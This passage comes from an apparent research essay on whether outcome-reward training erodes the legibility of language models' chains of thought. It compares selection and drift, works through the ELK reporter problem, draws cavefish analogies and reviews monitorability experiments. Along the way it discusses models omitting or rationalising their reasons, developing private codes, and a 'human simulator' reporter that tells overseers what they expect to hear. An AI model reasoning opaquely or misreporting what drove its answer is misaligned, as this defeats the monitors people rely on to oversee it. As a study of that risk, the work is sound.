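where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model writes the text *y* and *q*(*y*) is the probability that the trained model does. The divergence is zero if the two behave identically, and large if the trained model often writes things that the original hardly ever wrote.

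In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 attempts are opaque, and 7 of those succeed, along with 45 of the legible ones. A model that reproduces all the successes in their original proportions has a divergence of −ln 0.52, or 0.65. Keeping only the legible successes gives −ln 0.45, or 0.80, and keeping only the opaque ones gives −ln 0.07, or 2.66. According to the theorem, training leads to the first model, where the opaque share rises from 10% to 13.5% (7 of every 52 attempts) and stays there.

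But in the earlier table, the same starting point led to an opaque share of 76% after ten rounds. The two calculations make different assumptions about what the model can learn. The theorem assumes that it can learn to write exactly the texts that succeeded, which leaves nothing to improve once the failures are gone. The table assumes that it can only choose between two styles, each with a fixed failure rate. The theorem's assumption may be roughly right for problems the model has practised many times. On new problems the model can reuse only a style, not an old text, so the table is probably the better guide. Staying close to the starting model protects legibility when legible attempts can earn full marks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this when they can't.

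Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use. They rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. On the science questions, methods that trained the model on its own attempts matched the accuracy of methods that used outside examples, but with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. They were studying how much models forget, not how readable they are, and didn't test frontier models. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a similar limit on how far each update can move the model. That limit is measured from the model's current version, so thousands of updates could still take it far from the original.

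The policy gradient can also favour the more common of two equally rewarded strategies, because plain gradient ascent changes each strategy's score in proportion to how often the model already uses it. Suppose a model uses a legible strategy in 60% of its attempts and an opaque one in 5%. Both always succeed, and all other attempts fail. The legible strategy's score then rises twelve times as fast as the opaque one's, so its lead grows. This effect helps legibility as long as most successful attempts are legible, but it would entrench an opaque style if that became more common.

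Reinforcement learning also searches differently from methods that use calculus to adjust the reasoning itself. The model must choose an actual word at each step, and the training signal doesn't flow back through that choice. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the search therefore stays mostly within a range of behaviour inherited from pretraining. If the signal could flow through the words, it would nudge them towards whatever was useful for the next computation, whether or not the result meant anything to a person. The researchers accept that reinforcement learning can still make a chain of thought illegible in practice.

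How much this head start matters depends on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a model that has to choose the right subtask at each step. Outcome reward strengthens the correct reasoning if the model begins with a high enough chance of choosing correctly. Otherwise, training can settle on a flawed method that reaches the right answer only some of the time. A model could get stuck like this on a problem such as Tyrion's face masks, where the working is muddled but the total is correct.

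Pretraining makes a model likely to start out readable and unlikely to stumble on a private code, because people rarely write in one. But people leave out their reasons all the time, and often give a respectable reason in place of the real one, so a model trained on human writing has already learned to omit and rationalise.

### More ways to be opaque

Some people expect opacity because there are so many ways to be opaque. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general argument that if a space contains far more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. For example, if a clear solution uses 20 technical terms, a model could swap them with one another in 20! ways, or about 2.4 quintillion, without losing any information, and nearly all of the results would baffle a reader.

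Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this kind of reasoning as it is applied to scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. They parody the argument with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs, and a network trained on 992 of them could in principle give any answer to the rest. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples get the other sums wrong, so by counting alone we should expect the network to fail on new sums. In practice it generalises. Training can still reach bad solutions if it is designed to. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and many of these were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

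Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to assume that every possibility is equally likely. One commenter on the essay replied that counting still works if we weight each possibility by its probability. Suppose the solution in the 20-term example uses those terms 60 times in all, and each time the model is ten times less likely to write a swapped term than the right one. Each coded version is then 10⁶⁰ times less likely than the clear one, and all 2.4 quintillion coded versions together are still more than 10⁴¹ times less likely than the clear one.

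The answer is very sensitive to these probabilities. A model can pick up a code from its own earlier text, so perhaps only the first use of each term is unlikely. Then the coded versions together are only about 41 times less likely than the clear one. If each first use were eight times less likely instead of ten, the coded versions together would be more likely than the clear one. Belrose and Pope are right that the raw count proves nothing, but it doesn't follow that opaque strategies are rare. For a given model, it is better to sample a few thousand attempts and count the opaque ones.

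### Simplicity and speed

Sampling shows where a model starts, but not which strategy training will favour when several earn the same reward. To predict that, people often appeal to a bias towards simplicity (solutions with short descriptions) or speed (solutions that take little computation).

Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity are the same argument. For the 20 terms, picking out one of the 2.4 quintillion codes takes about 61 bits of information. If every extra bit halves a strategy's weight, each code's weight falls by a factor of about 2⁶¹, but there are also about 2⁶¹ codes, so the two effects cancel. The instruction to use a code at all still takes extra bits that plain English doesn't need, so this kind of simplicity bias slightly favours English however many codes there are.

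This calculation leaves out the length of a description of English itself, which is reasonable for a model that already knows English. For a network starting from nothing, that description would be enormous, and a bare code might be much simpler. Belrose and Pope also warn that "simple" is ambiguous. If it just means "likely", then saying that training favours simple strategies explains nothing, so the argument needs independent evidence about what networks find simple.

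A bias towards speed should discourage elaborate lies and encourage omissions, at least when the omitted step is short enough for the model to do without writing it out. A model that gives a false reason has to keep track of both the real reason and the cover story, which takes more computation than telling the truth. Leaving the reason out takes less computation than either.

### Two reporters with the same score

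Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which the reward can't distinguish an honest strategy from a misleading one. The SmartVault's AI includes a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. To do this well, it must represent facts the camera doesn't show, such as whether a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the right answers.

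One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. In simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that nobody could spot on camera, the direct translator gives the answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator gives the answer that it is still there.

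When the direct translator and the human simulator score equally, which one is learned depends on the bias of the learning method. The direct translator seems simpler, since it only needs to convert between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But the direct translator may have to grow as the predictor becomes more advanced, for example if the predictor reasons about atoms and the questions are about people in a room, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the direct translator grows enough, a penalty on complexity would favour the human simulator.

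A penalty on computing time seems more promising, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. The penalty fails if the human reasoning in the training cases is easy and the predictor is so large that looking things up in it takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the others and did not rule out the approach. Other proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could pass that test by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video.

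These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, but they don't measure how often it would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe one plausible way it would fail. They also assumed for most of the argument that people label the training cases perfectly. If people instead mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, the misleading human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990, so the reward directly favours the simulator. Under the proportional reweighting described earlier, the simulator's odds would double about every 69 rounds.

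Pretraining may not help here either. Learning to predict human text teaches a model to write what a person would write, which is close to what the human simulator does. Christiano and colleagues think language models may become harder to understand as they pass human abilities. If so, it would be less and less clear whether they are reporting what they have worked out or just predicting what a person would say. A model could stay perfectly readable throughout and still give the wrong answer about the diamond.

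### Which assumptions each claim needs

The selection claim, the strong version of the argument, holds only if opaque strategies earn more reward and the model tries them. A learning bias could also make opaque strategies more common at equal reward, but through a different mechanism. The permission claim, the weak version, requires very little of this.

| Assumption | Where it is most likely to hold | Selection claim | Permission claim |
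|---|---|---|---|
| Some opaque strategies score as well as legible ones | Almost any task graded only on results | Needed | Needed |
| Opaque attempts succeed more often | Judges who give unclear work the benefit of the doubt; tasks whose best solutions are too complicated to follow | Needed, unless opacity pays by saving words | Not needed |
| Writing has a price, and cheaper text is harder to follow | Length caps and length penalties; reasoning short enough to do inside the network | Needed, unless opaque attempts succeed more often | Not needed |
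| The model already makes opaque attempts fairly often | Omitted or false reasons, which are common in human text; much less so private codes | Needed | Needs only that such attempts are possible |
| The learning method's bias towards legible strategies is too weak to cancel their lower reward | Long training; models whose starting text is already hard to read | Needed | Not needed |
| Opaque strategies outnumber legible ones | Almost everywhere, though the count means little until weighted by probability | Not needed | Not needed |

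## How legibility can decay when nothing selects for or against it

The drift claim is that legibility can fall during training even if opaque attempts never receive more reward than legible ones. "Drift" can refer to two processes, and only one of them gives a reason to expect legibility to fall.

### Undirected drift and biased change

In undirected drift, a trait changes at random, with no preferred direction. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are opaque, opaque and legible attempts succeed equally often, and each update makes the model copy the mix of styles in its last 100 successes. By chance, that mix will usually include between 7 and 13 opaque attempts, and the next round starts from the new mix. The expected change is zero in every round, but if the run goes on long enough, one style dies out by chance and copying can't bring it back. Each run therefore ends at 0% or 100% opaque.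 Since the average over many runs has to stay at 10%, one run in ten ends up fully opaque and the other nine fully legible. So undirected drift would make runs differ from one another without lowering average legibility across them.

Biased change has a direction because more changes damage the trait than repair it. Swapping two words at random usually makes a clear proof harder to follow and almost never makes a garbled one clear. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) explain in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* that new mutations likewise tend to reduce fitness in well-adapted organisms, and that natural selection keeps removing the harmful ones. Without that selection, harmful mutations accumulate.

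Bacteria can lose an ability they don't use. In a long-running experiment, twelve lines of *E. coli* grew for 50,000 generations without meeting an antibiotic. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* compared the evolved bacteria with their ancestor on 15 antibiotics and found ten times as many clear losses of resistance as clear gains. Biased mutation could explain this, but so could selection, if mutations that helped the bacteria grow also weakened their resistance.

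### Loss balanced against selection

Biased change is easy to calculate. Let *L* be the share of a model's strategies that are legible. Suppose each update turns a fraction *u* of the legible ones opaque and a fraction *v* of the opaque ones legible:

*L*′ = *L* − *uL* + *v*(1 − *L*).

The share stops changing when losses equal repairs, at *L*\* = *v* / (*u* + *v*). Starting from full legibility, the share after *t* updates is

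*L*ₜ = *L*\* + (1 − *L*\*)(1 − *u* − *v*)ᵗ.

If *u* is 0.2% and *v* is 0.01%, legibility falls to about 38% after 500 updates and eventually settles near 5%. Reward does not cause any of this decline. In Price's equation, all of it appears in the second term, which measures changes within types.

Now suppose legible strategies earn 2% more reward than opaque ones. Let *s* be that advantage and *q* the opaque share. Each update creates about *u*(1 − *q*) of new opacity, and selection removes about *sq*(1 − *q*). The two are equal when

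*q* = *u* / *s* = 0.002 / 0.02 = 10%.

| Updates | Legible share, equal reward | Legible share, legible earns 2% more | Legible share, opaque earns 2% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 82% | 91% | 59% |
| 500 | 38% | 90% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 90% | under 1% |

A 2% advantage for legible strategies, such as succeeding 51% of the time rather than 50%, keeps nine strategies in ten legible. An advantage of 0.4% would leave about half of them opaque. If the advantage is smaller than the loss rate, legibility falls almost as far as it would with no advantage. Real updates are usually much smaller than in this example, but that slows both loss and selection, and the balance depends on their ratio.

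In the last column, biased change and selection work together. Selection alone could have no effect, because the model starts with no opaque strategies. Biased change introduces a few, and selection then makes them more common. Biased change can therefore matter a great deal even where selection accounts for most of the increase in opaque strategies.

The balance also lasts only while legible attempts earn more reward than opaque ones. They stop earning more once the model can solve nearly all its practice problems in either style. Under the usual training recipes, problems that the model always solves produce no updates, but harder problems still do, and those updates can change how it writes on all problems.

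### Where the changes come from

Training rewards or penalizes each attempt as a whole, but *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) points out that the resulting updates needn't be equally good for every token. A stray word like "marigold" in the middle of a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

The update may even be larger for the stray word than for a more likely one. According to *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the size of the update depends on the factor 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gave the token. The factor is 0.99 for a token with a 1% probability and 0.01 for a token with a 99% probability. Developers can't just discard the updates to unlikely tokens, because the same paper found them essential to the gains in reasoning.

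Outcome reward makes a word more likely when it appears in a successful attempt and less likely when it appears in a failed one. If the word has no bearing on success, these changes cancel on average across possible batches, but not within any single batch, and the leftover noise accumulates. This noise doesn't favour any particular word, but it can still reduce legibility if most random changes to readable text make it less readable.

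The amount of noise depends on how many attempts go into each update. Population size plays a similar role in genetics. Rétaux and Casane (2013), in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, give the example of a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1%. In a population of 250, it is about 58% as likely to spread to the whole population as a mutation with no effect, but in a population of 2,500 it is only about 0.05% as likely. A slight disadvantage to opaque writing could likewise have little effect in small batches but matter in large ones.

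Training can change a model a lot even when the reward carries no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a partly trained version of OLMo 2, an open language model, that got 13.5% of a set of arithmetic problems right. They trained it on a fixed collection of attempts with randomly assigned rewards. Over 16 runs of 500 updates each, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but one run reached 80%. A slightly earlier version of the model, trained on the same attempts and rewards, gained 0.6 points on average and never exceeded 9.5%.

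Most of this is scatter between runs, as undirected drift predicts. But the average was above zero, so there was some bias too, in this case towards a skill the model already partly had. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in one run of a later version rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The researchers measured accuracy, not readability, so the experiments show that uninformative rewards can change a model a lot, but not that such rewards make its writing worse.

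Many training recipes cap how far one update can raise a token's probability in proportion to its old value. With a cap of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that this can favour responses the model already prefers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, under random rewards, such caps consistently made outputs less varied in many model families. Researchers still disagree about whether this explains the gains in accuracy. If a model starts out writing plainly, a bias towards its existing habits should protect legibility, so biased change needn't always favour opacity.

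Changes can also pass from one model to the next when a developer trains a new model on an older model's chains of thought. In the worked example, two models that each start from plain English and train for 500 updates both end up 38% legible. If the second instead starts where the first stopped, it ends at 16%. Filtering the older model's chains of thought for readability would help, but filtering only for correct answers would not.

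Inheritance may also make a language more orderly. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) reviews research on iterated learning, in which each generation of agents learns its language from the last. Researchers have used iterated learning to counter drift, since passing a language on tends to favour forms that are easy to teach.

### Language drift between translators

Drift of this kind appeared in much smaller systems years before reasoning models existed. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected two small translation networks that had already been trained on human translations. One turned French into English, and the other turned that English into German. The team then trained them together, rewarding the first network according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, without scoring the English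 in between.

They measured both languages with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the English-to-German network trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, nothing holding the English in place | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, with a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
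| Both trained, with a reward for plausible English that also matches a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The German improved while the English deteriorated. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The second network still produced the German for "man", although the word was missing from the English. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 test examples where the human translation had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

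In the first three rows, the German score rose by another two points when the English was free to change, which looks like selection for opacity. But the last two rows show higher German scores with most of the English intact, so broken English was evidently not the best code available, just the one training reached when nothing constrained the English.

The comparison is imperfect because the extra rewards came from models trained on more text and pictures, which may have helped by themselves, and because the results average only three runs per method. There was probably also some selection against grammar. Nothing encouraged the first network to end its messages, and it tended to repeat itself, so the team capped each message at the length of the French sentence. Under a cap, words that carry content are more useful than words that only make a sentence grammatical, and Lee and colleagues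 suggest that the pressure to pass on content may have made the grammar worse.

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* distinguishes structural drift, where sentences stop being grammatical, from semantic drift, where they stop meaning what they should. It also describes pragmatic drift, where a speaker and a listener adapt to each other until a human interprets a message differently from how the speaker means it. A reasoning model is both speaker and listener because it reads its own chain of thought, and a single training update changes both how it writes and how it reads. Some people have proposed that language drift explains the odd vocabulary in the reasoning of certain OpenAI models. Those models start out far better at English than the two small translators were, so the analogy makes drift plausible but doesn't show how fast it would happen.

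### What holds legibility in place

The most common restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A typical version subtracts β ln(*q* / *p*) from the model's reward for each token, where *q* is the token's current probability, *p* is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a word's probability has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, each use lowers the reward by 6.9β. For a model that began by writing plainly, the penalty works like a small reward for legibility, and the balance formula shows that a small reward can be enough.

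*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives an example from a system that describes pictures to another agent. When trained without the penalty, the system produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With the penalty, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is an ordinary sentence except for the wrong preposition.

Such a penalty discourages useful new habits as well as useless ones, so developers have a reason to weaken or drop it. Text that sounds ordinary can also carry an unusual meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that a rule requiring plausible English would permit "democracy is a political system" as a code for two elephants and a lion, which is why they added pictures.

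Legibility also has some protection when a model needs its written intermediate results to reach the answer. An update that garbles those results makes the model fail, and the next update makes the garbling less likely. The protection is only partial, because the answer doesn't suffer if the way the model writes and the way it reads its own text change together. There is no such protection on tasks where the model doesn't need to write anything.

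*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes such tasks. The researchers measured whether models' chains of thought affected their answers, and whether an outside checker could reach the same answers from the chains alone. On tasks where the chains scored poorly on both measures by the end of training, a model trained without reasoning improved about as much as one trained with it. The models still produced chains of thought, but training put little pressure on them to keep the chains legible.

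### Vestigial reasoning

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that patterns of reasoning often survive because they once accompanied reward, even when the model doesn't need them. Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to make chains of thought efficient, with no unnecessary tokens, but came to think that training is much cruder. It reinforces whatever appeared in successful attempts, including some text left over from earlier stages of training.

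Suppose a model earns reward by following a simple rule that nobody has told it. Early on, attempts that mention the relevant fact tend to follow the rule, so mentioning it correlates with reward and becomes more common. Meanwhile, the network learns to go straight from the question to the answer. Once it can do that reliably, attempts succeed with or without the mention, so mentioning the fact no longer correlates with reward. The model keeps mentioning it about as often as it did at that point. Biddulph offers this to explain why the share of chains in which the model admits to using a leaked answer rises slightly during outcome training and then levels off.

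One way to test whether a model's reasoning is vestigial is to make it answer without reasoning. At Biddulph's request, Andy Arditi tried this on a model trained to approve loans by a hidden rule. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning, and 73.6% or 81.3% of the time without it, depending on the prompt. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but if guessing would score 50%, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so part of the reasoning could still have been helping it follow the rule.

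*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* distinguishes relaxed selection, where a trait has stopped being useful, from reversed selection, where it has become harmful. A useless but harmless behaviour can last for many generations while mutations slowly degrade it, whereas a harmful one tends to disappear sooner.

A commenter on Biddulph's essay guessed that a length penalty would remove most vestigial text from reasoning models' output. Biddulph agreed that it probably would, but advised against the penalty because it would also encourage models to hide more reasoning in fewer words.

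In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), models earned reward according to the log-probability they gave the correct answer. Early in training, longer chains of thought were associated with lower reward. On tasks whose answers a program can't check, the chains shrank to about 10 tokens, including formatting, and never grew longer again. The resulting models performed much like ones trained on the answers alone, so it seems that text can disappear when it isn't needed and lowers reward.

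Vestigial reasoning can be readable, which makes it easy to trust too much. It may also be accurate, naming the fact that determines the answer. But if further training changes the rule the network follows, nothing makes the text change with it.

### Eyes and pigment in cavefish

Biologists who study cave animals have long had to tell decay from selection. The Mexican tetra is a small fish with sighted, coloured populations in rivers and blind, pale populations in caves. Darwin found it hard to imagine how useless eyes could harm an animal in the dark, and attributed their loss to disuse. In the modern version of that view, mutations accumulate in genes that selection no longer protects. The alternative view is that eyes are a disadvantage in a cave, so fish with smaller ones do better.

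The two forms can interbreed, so Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007) could test these ideas in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*. They bred 539 second-generation hybrids and looked for regions of the genome where the cave version was associated with a difference in eye size, lens size or the number of pigment cells. If selection shrank the eyes, nearly all the cave versions should make them smaller, whereas undirected drift should have left some that make them bigger.

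All 12 of the eye and lens regions reduced size. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only about once in 2,000 tries. Of the 13 pigment regions, 8 reduced the number of pigment cells and 5 increased it, about what coin tosses would give. Protas and colleagues concluded that selection had removed the eyes, while pigment had been lost through drift or as a side effect of other changes. They also questioned Darwin's premise, because the retina is one of the tissues that uses the most energy in the body, and it uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light.

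But the coin comparison rules out only undirected drift. Most mutations that disrupt eye development presumably make the eye smaller, so they would push in the same direction even without selection. Tests based on direction generally have this problem. The statistic in *An evolutionary compass for detecting signals of polygenic selection and mutational bias*, for example, responds to biased mutation as well as to selection, although the two leave different patterns in the data. Protas and colleagues relied partly on the contrast with pigment, reasoning that the two traits would not look so different if mutations had simply accumulated.

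Later work weakened that contrast. Gross, Powers and colleagues (2016), in *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus*, found that some hybrids were darker than any surface fish, and that all of these had malformed eyes and behaved as if blind. Blindness seems to darken the skin. A cave gene that shrinks the eyes could therefore increase pigment as a side effect, so the mixed directions aren't necessarily evidence of drift. Losing pigment may also have a benefit. Bilandžija, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *A Potential Benefit of Albinism in Astyanax Cavefish*, linked the loss to higher levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, which influence feeding and sleep.

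Even strong evidence that selection occurred does not show which trait it acted on. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* accepts that the uniform direction of the eye genes' effects points to selection, but notes that selection may have acted on another trait that changes along with the eyes. Sober's distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* applies here again.

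Whole-genome studies have since given mixed results. *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* (Moran, Richards and colleagues, 2023) found signs of selection on genes for both eyes and pigment, often in the same genes in fish whose ancestors had entered caves separately. Roback and colleagues (2025) studied mutations that cut a gene's protein short. According to a summary by the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution, relaxed selection accounts for most of the build-up of these mutations in cave populations, while a few of the affected genes show signs of selection. Both processes can evidently operate in the same fish at the same time, and there is no reason to expect only one of them in a language model.

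### Telling drift from selection in a training run

Researchers can repeat a training run, unlike the evolution of cavefish. Suppose eight runs start from the same model and differ only in their random seeds. If drift is undirected, each run is as likely to become more legible as less, so all eight would become less legible only about once in 256 tries. *Biotic interactions promote local adaptation to soil in plants* used the same reasoning in an evolution experiment, treating a change in one replicate as a sign of drift and a consistent change across replicates as a sign of selection.

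Biased change could also make legibility decline consistently across runs, so distinguishing it from selection requires a closer look at them. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* predicts that selection should work faster than neutral damage builds up, and that its steps should occur in a more predictable order. In a language model, selection for opacity should also be strongest where opacity increases reward most, such as on long problems with a tight word limit. But the details may still differ between runs. If shorthand earns more reward, every run might develop one with its own arbitrary vocabulary.

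Another test is to shuffle the rewards among the attempts at each question, which cuts the link between reward and behaviour. Training still updates the model, but the reward no longer favours anything. This is a better control than giving every attempt the same reward, because equal rewards produce no updates under most recipes, so drift would stop along with selection. If legibility falls as fast with shuffled rewards as in the normal run, selection isn't needed to explain the decline, but if legibility holds steady, selection becomes the likelier explanation. The random-reward experiments suggest that this test needs many runs, because results vary so much from run to run.

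Another test is to restore legibility, which should lower reward only if opacity was being selected for. In the translation experiment, the German was better when rewards kept the English readable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that adding a reward for reasoning that matters and can be checked improved the reasoning without lowering final accuracy. Both results fit drift better than selection.

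Finally, researchers can change the amount of noise, for example by using smaller batches. More noise should speed up drift, but it shouldn't strengthen selection. Biologists have made a similar comparison in *E. coli*, using lines from the long-running experiment that mutate much faster than others. As *The problem of mediocre generalists* recounts, after 20,000 generations the fast-mutating lines had lost no more of their ability to live in other environments than the rest, which pointed to selection. When a second team tested the lines after 50,000 generations, with a different method and more nutrients, the fast-mutating lines had lost more, which pointed to accumulated mutations. A short training run could mislead in the same way, because selection acts quickly and drift may take much longer to show.

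## Experiments that reward only correct answers

In experiments since 2024, accurate rewards that depend only on the final answer have made models' written reasoning more informative, left it much the same or turned it into filler. The result depended partly on what the researchers measured and partly on whether the model needed to write anything to solve the task.

### Early gains that level off

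The most encouraging results come from *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, in which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small open models that already wrote long chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. The models earned reward for correct answers, plus a bonus a tenth as large for using the required layout. Some runs used only maths, code or science problems. Others used instruction-following problems, where a program checks whether the answer meets constraints such as a word limit, or a mixture of problem types.

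To measure monitorability, the team added misleading hints to test questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer, or a fake snippet of grading code that accepted only that answer. A second language model, the monitor, then read each chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the final answer.

The score combines the monitor's detection rate with its false-alarm rate, and a perfect score is 1. Suppose a model answers B in 20% of its attempts at the plain question, and in 80% when the hint points to B. The hint accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points, or three-quarters. If the monitor flags 30% of the attempts that answered B, its detection rate for answers that the hint changed is scored as 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%. If it also raises false alarms on 10% of the other attempts, the score is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

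| Training problems | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction-following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over both models and several sets of test questions. Monitorability rose early in every case, then mostly stalled. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in research from 2025. In that research, outcome training at first made models more open about what had influenced them, but the improvement stopped well short of full disclosure.

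The way Xiong and colleagues calculated the gains probably exaggerates the contrast. The early figure is the highest score in the first 300 steps, so random variation between checkpoints inflates it, and the later figure is measured from that peak. The averages also hide some losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code.

Instruction-following data helped most when combined with other problems. Adding it to the mixture raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.63 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.50 in the smaller one. Training on the other problems first and then on instructions raised the scores further, to 0.64 and 0.57, though those runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800. Instruction-following data alone was less reliable, since the smaller model peaked at 0.39, below the 0.42 it reached on the mixture without that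 data.

More capable models were not consistently more monitorable. In the smaller model, maths monitorability rose with maths performance, but the correlation was often negative in other subjects. In the larger model, the correlation was negative for maths and positive for code. Instruction-following ability didn't predict monitorability well either, so the benefit seems to come from how training changes the reasoning rather than from the skill it teaches.

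Xiong and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that training narrows the range of a model's writing, and a narrower set of reasoning patterns is easier to monitor. In the smaller model, the correlation between variety and monitorability on medical questions was about −0.82. The other is a shift in attention, which a Transformer uses to draw on earlier text. In more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, while the answer tended to draw less on the reasoning.

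That second finding is a reason for caution because the hint is part of the prompt. A model that attends closely to the prompt may be more likely to mention the hint even if its written reasoning has little effect on its answer. This could also explain why instruction-following data helps, since a model that has learned to check its work against a list of constraints is used to reading the prompt in detail. To test for this problem, the team changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed too. In Qwen3-4B the results mostly tracked the hint score, but in the smaller model they tracked it less closely on general questions.

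When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on maths with length caps of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens, average monitorability was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29. This decline is surprising because a tight cap should encourage shorthand. The researchers suggest that room to write encourages rambling, which is harder for a monitor to follow. The longer caps gave slightly better performance. Problem difficulty affected monitorability more than length did. Models trained on easy or medium problems scored 0.39 and 0.36, while those trained on hard problems scored 0.21, perhaps because they succeeded too rarely for training to reinforce any consistent way of reasoning.

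None of the training problems described by Xiong and colleagues contained these hints, so the reward did not directly encourage or discourage models from admitting that they used them. Monitorability still rose at first, which is consistent with the permission claim but not predicted by a simple version of the drift claim. The reward was also accurate, and Yan and Hewitt found that monitorability gets worse when the reward is inaccurate.

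### Whether the reasoning does any work

A model can mention a hint and still write reasoning that contributes nothing to its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, directly measures how much the reasoning contributes to the answer.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning, compares the model's confidence in its final answer partway through the reasoning with its confidence at the end. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it has to answer after the first *k* tokens of a chain of *T* tokens. Then

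causal importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where the sum runs over every *k* from 1 to *T*. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a chain has ten tokens, and the probability is 10% for the first five and 90% from the sixth onwards. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence between 10% and 90% is 0.53. It applies to half the tokens, so the score is about 0.27. If the probability were 90% from the first token, the score would be zero, because the model would have settled on its answer before doing any visible reasoning.

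The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the text contains enough to reach the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 if not. One trained model solved 91*a* + 101 = 2103 by subtracting 101 from both sides and dividing 2002 by 91. A reader can get 22 from that without the question. For a small Sudoku, the same trained model restated the rules and said it would apply them, so a reader without the grid could not solve the puzzle.

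The two measures detect different kinds of opacity. A private code that the model uses would have high causal importance but low sufficiency. A clear but false justification, like the loan model's three sentences about income and debt, could have high sufficiency and almost no causal importance.

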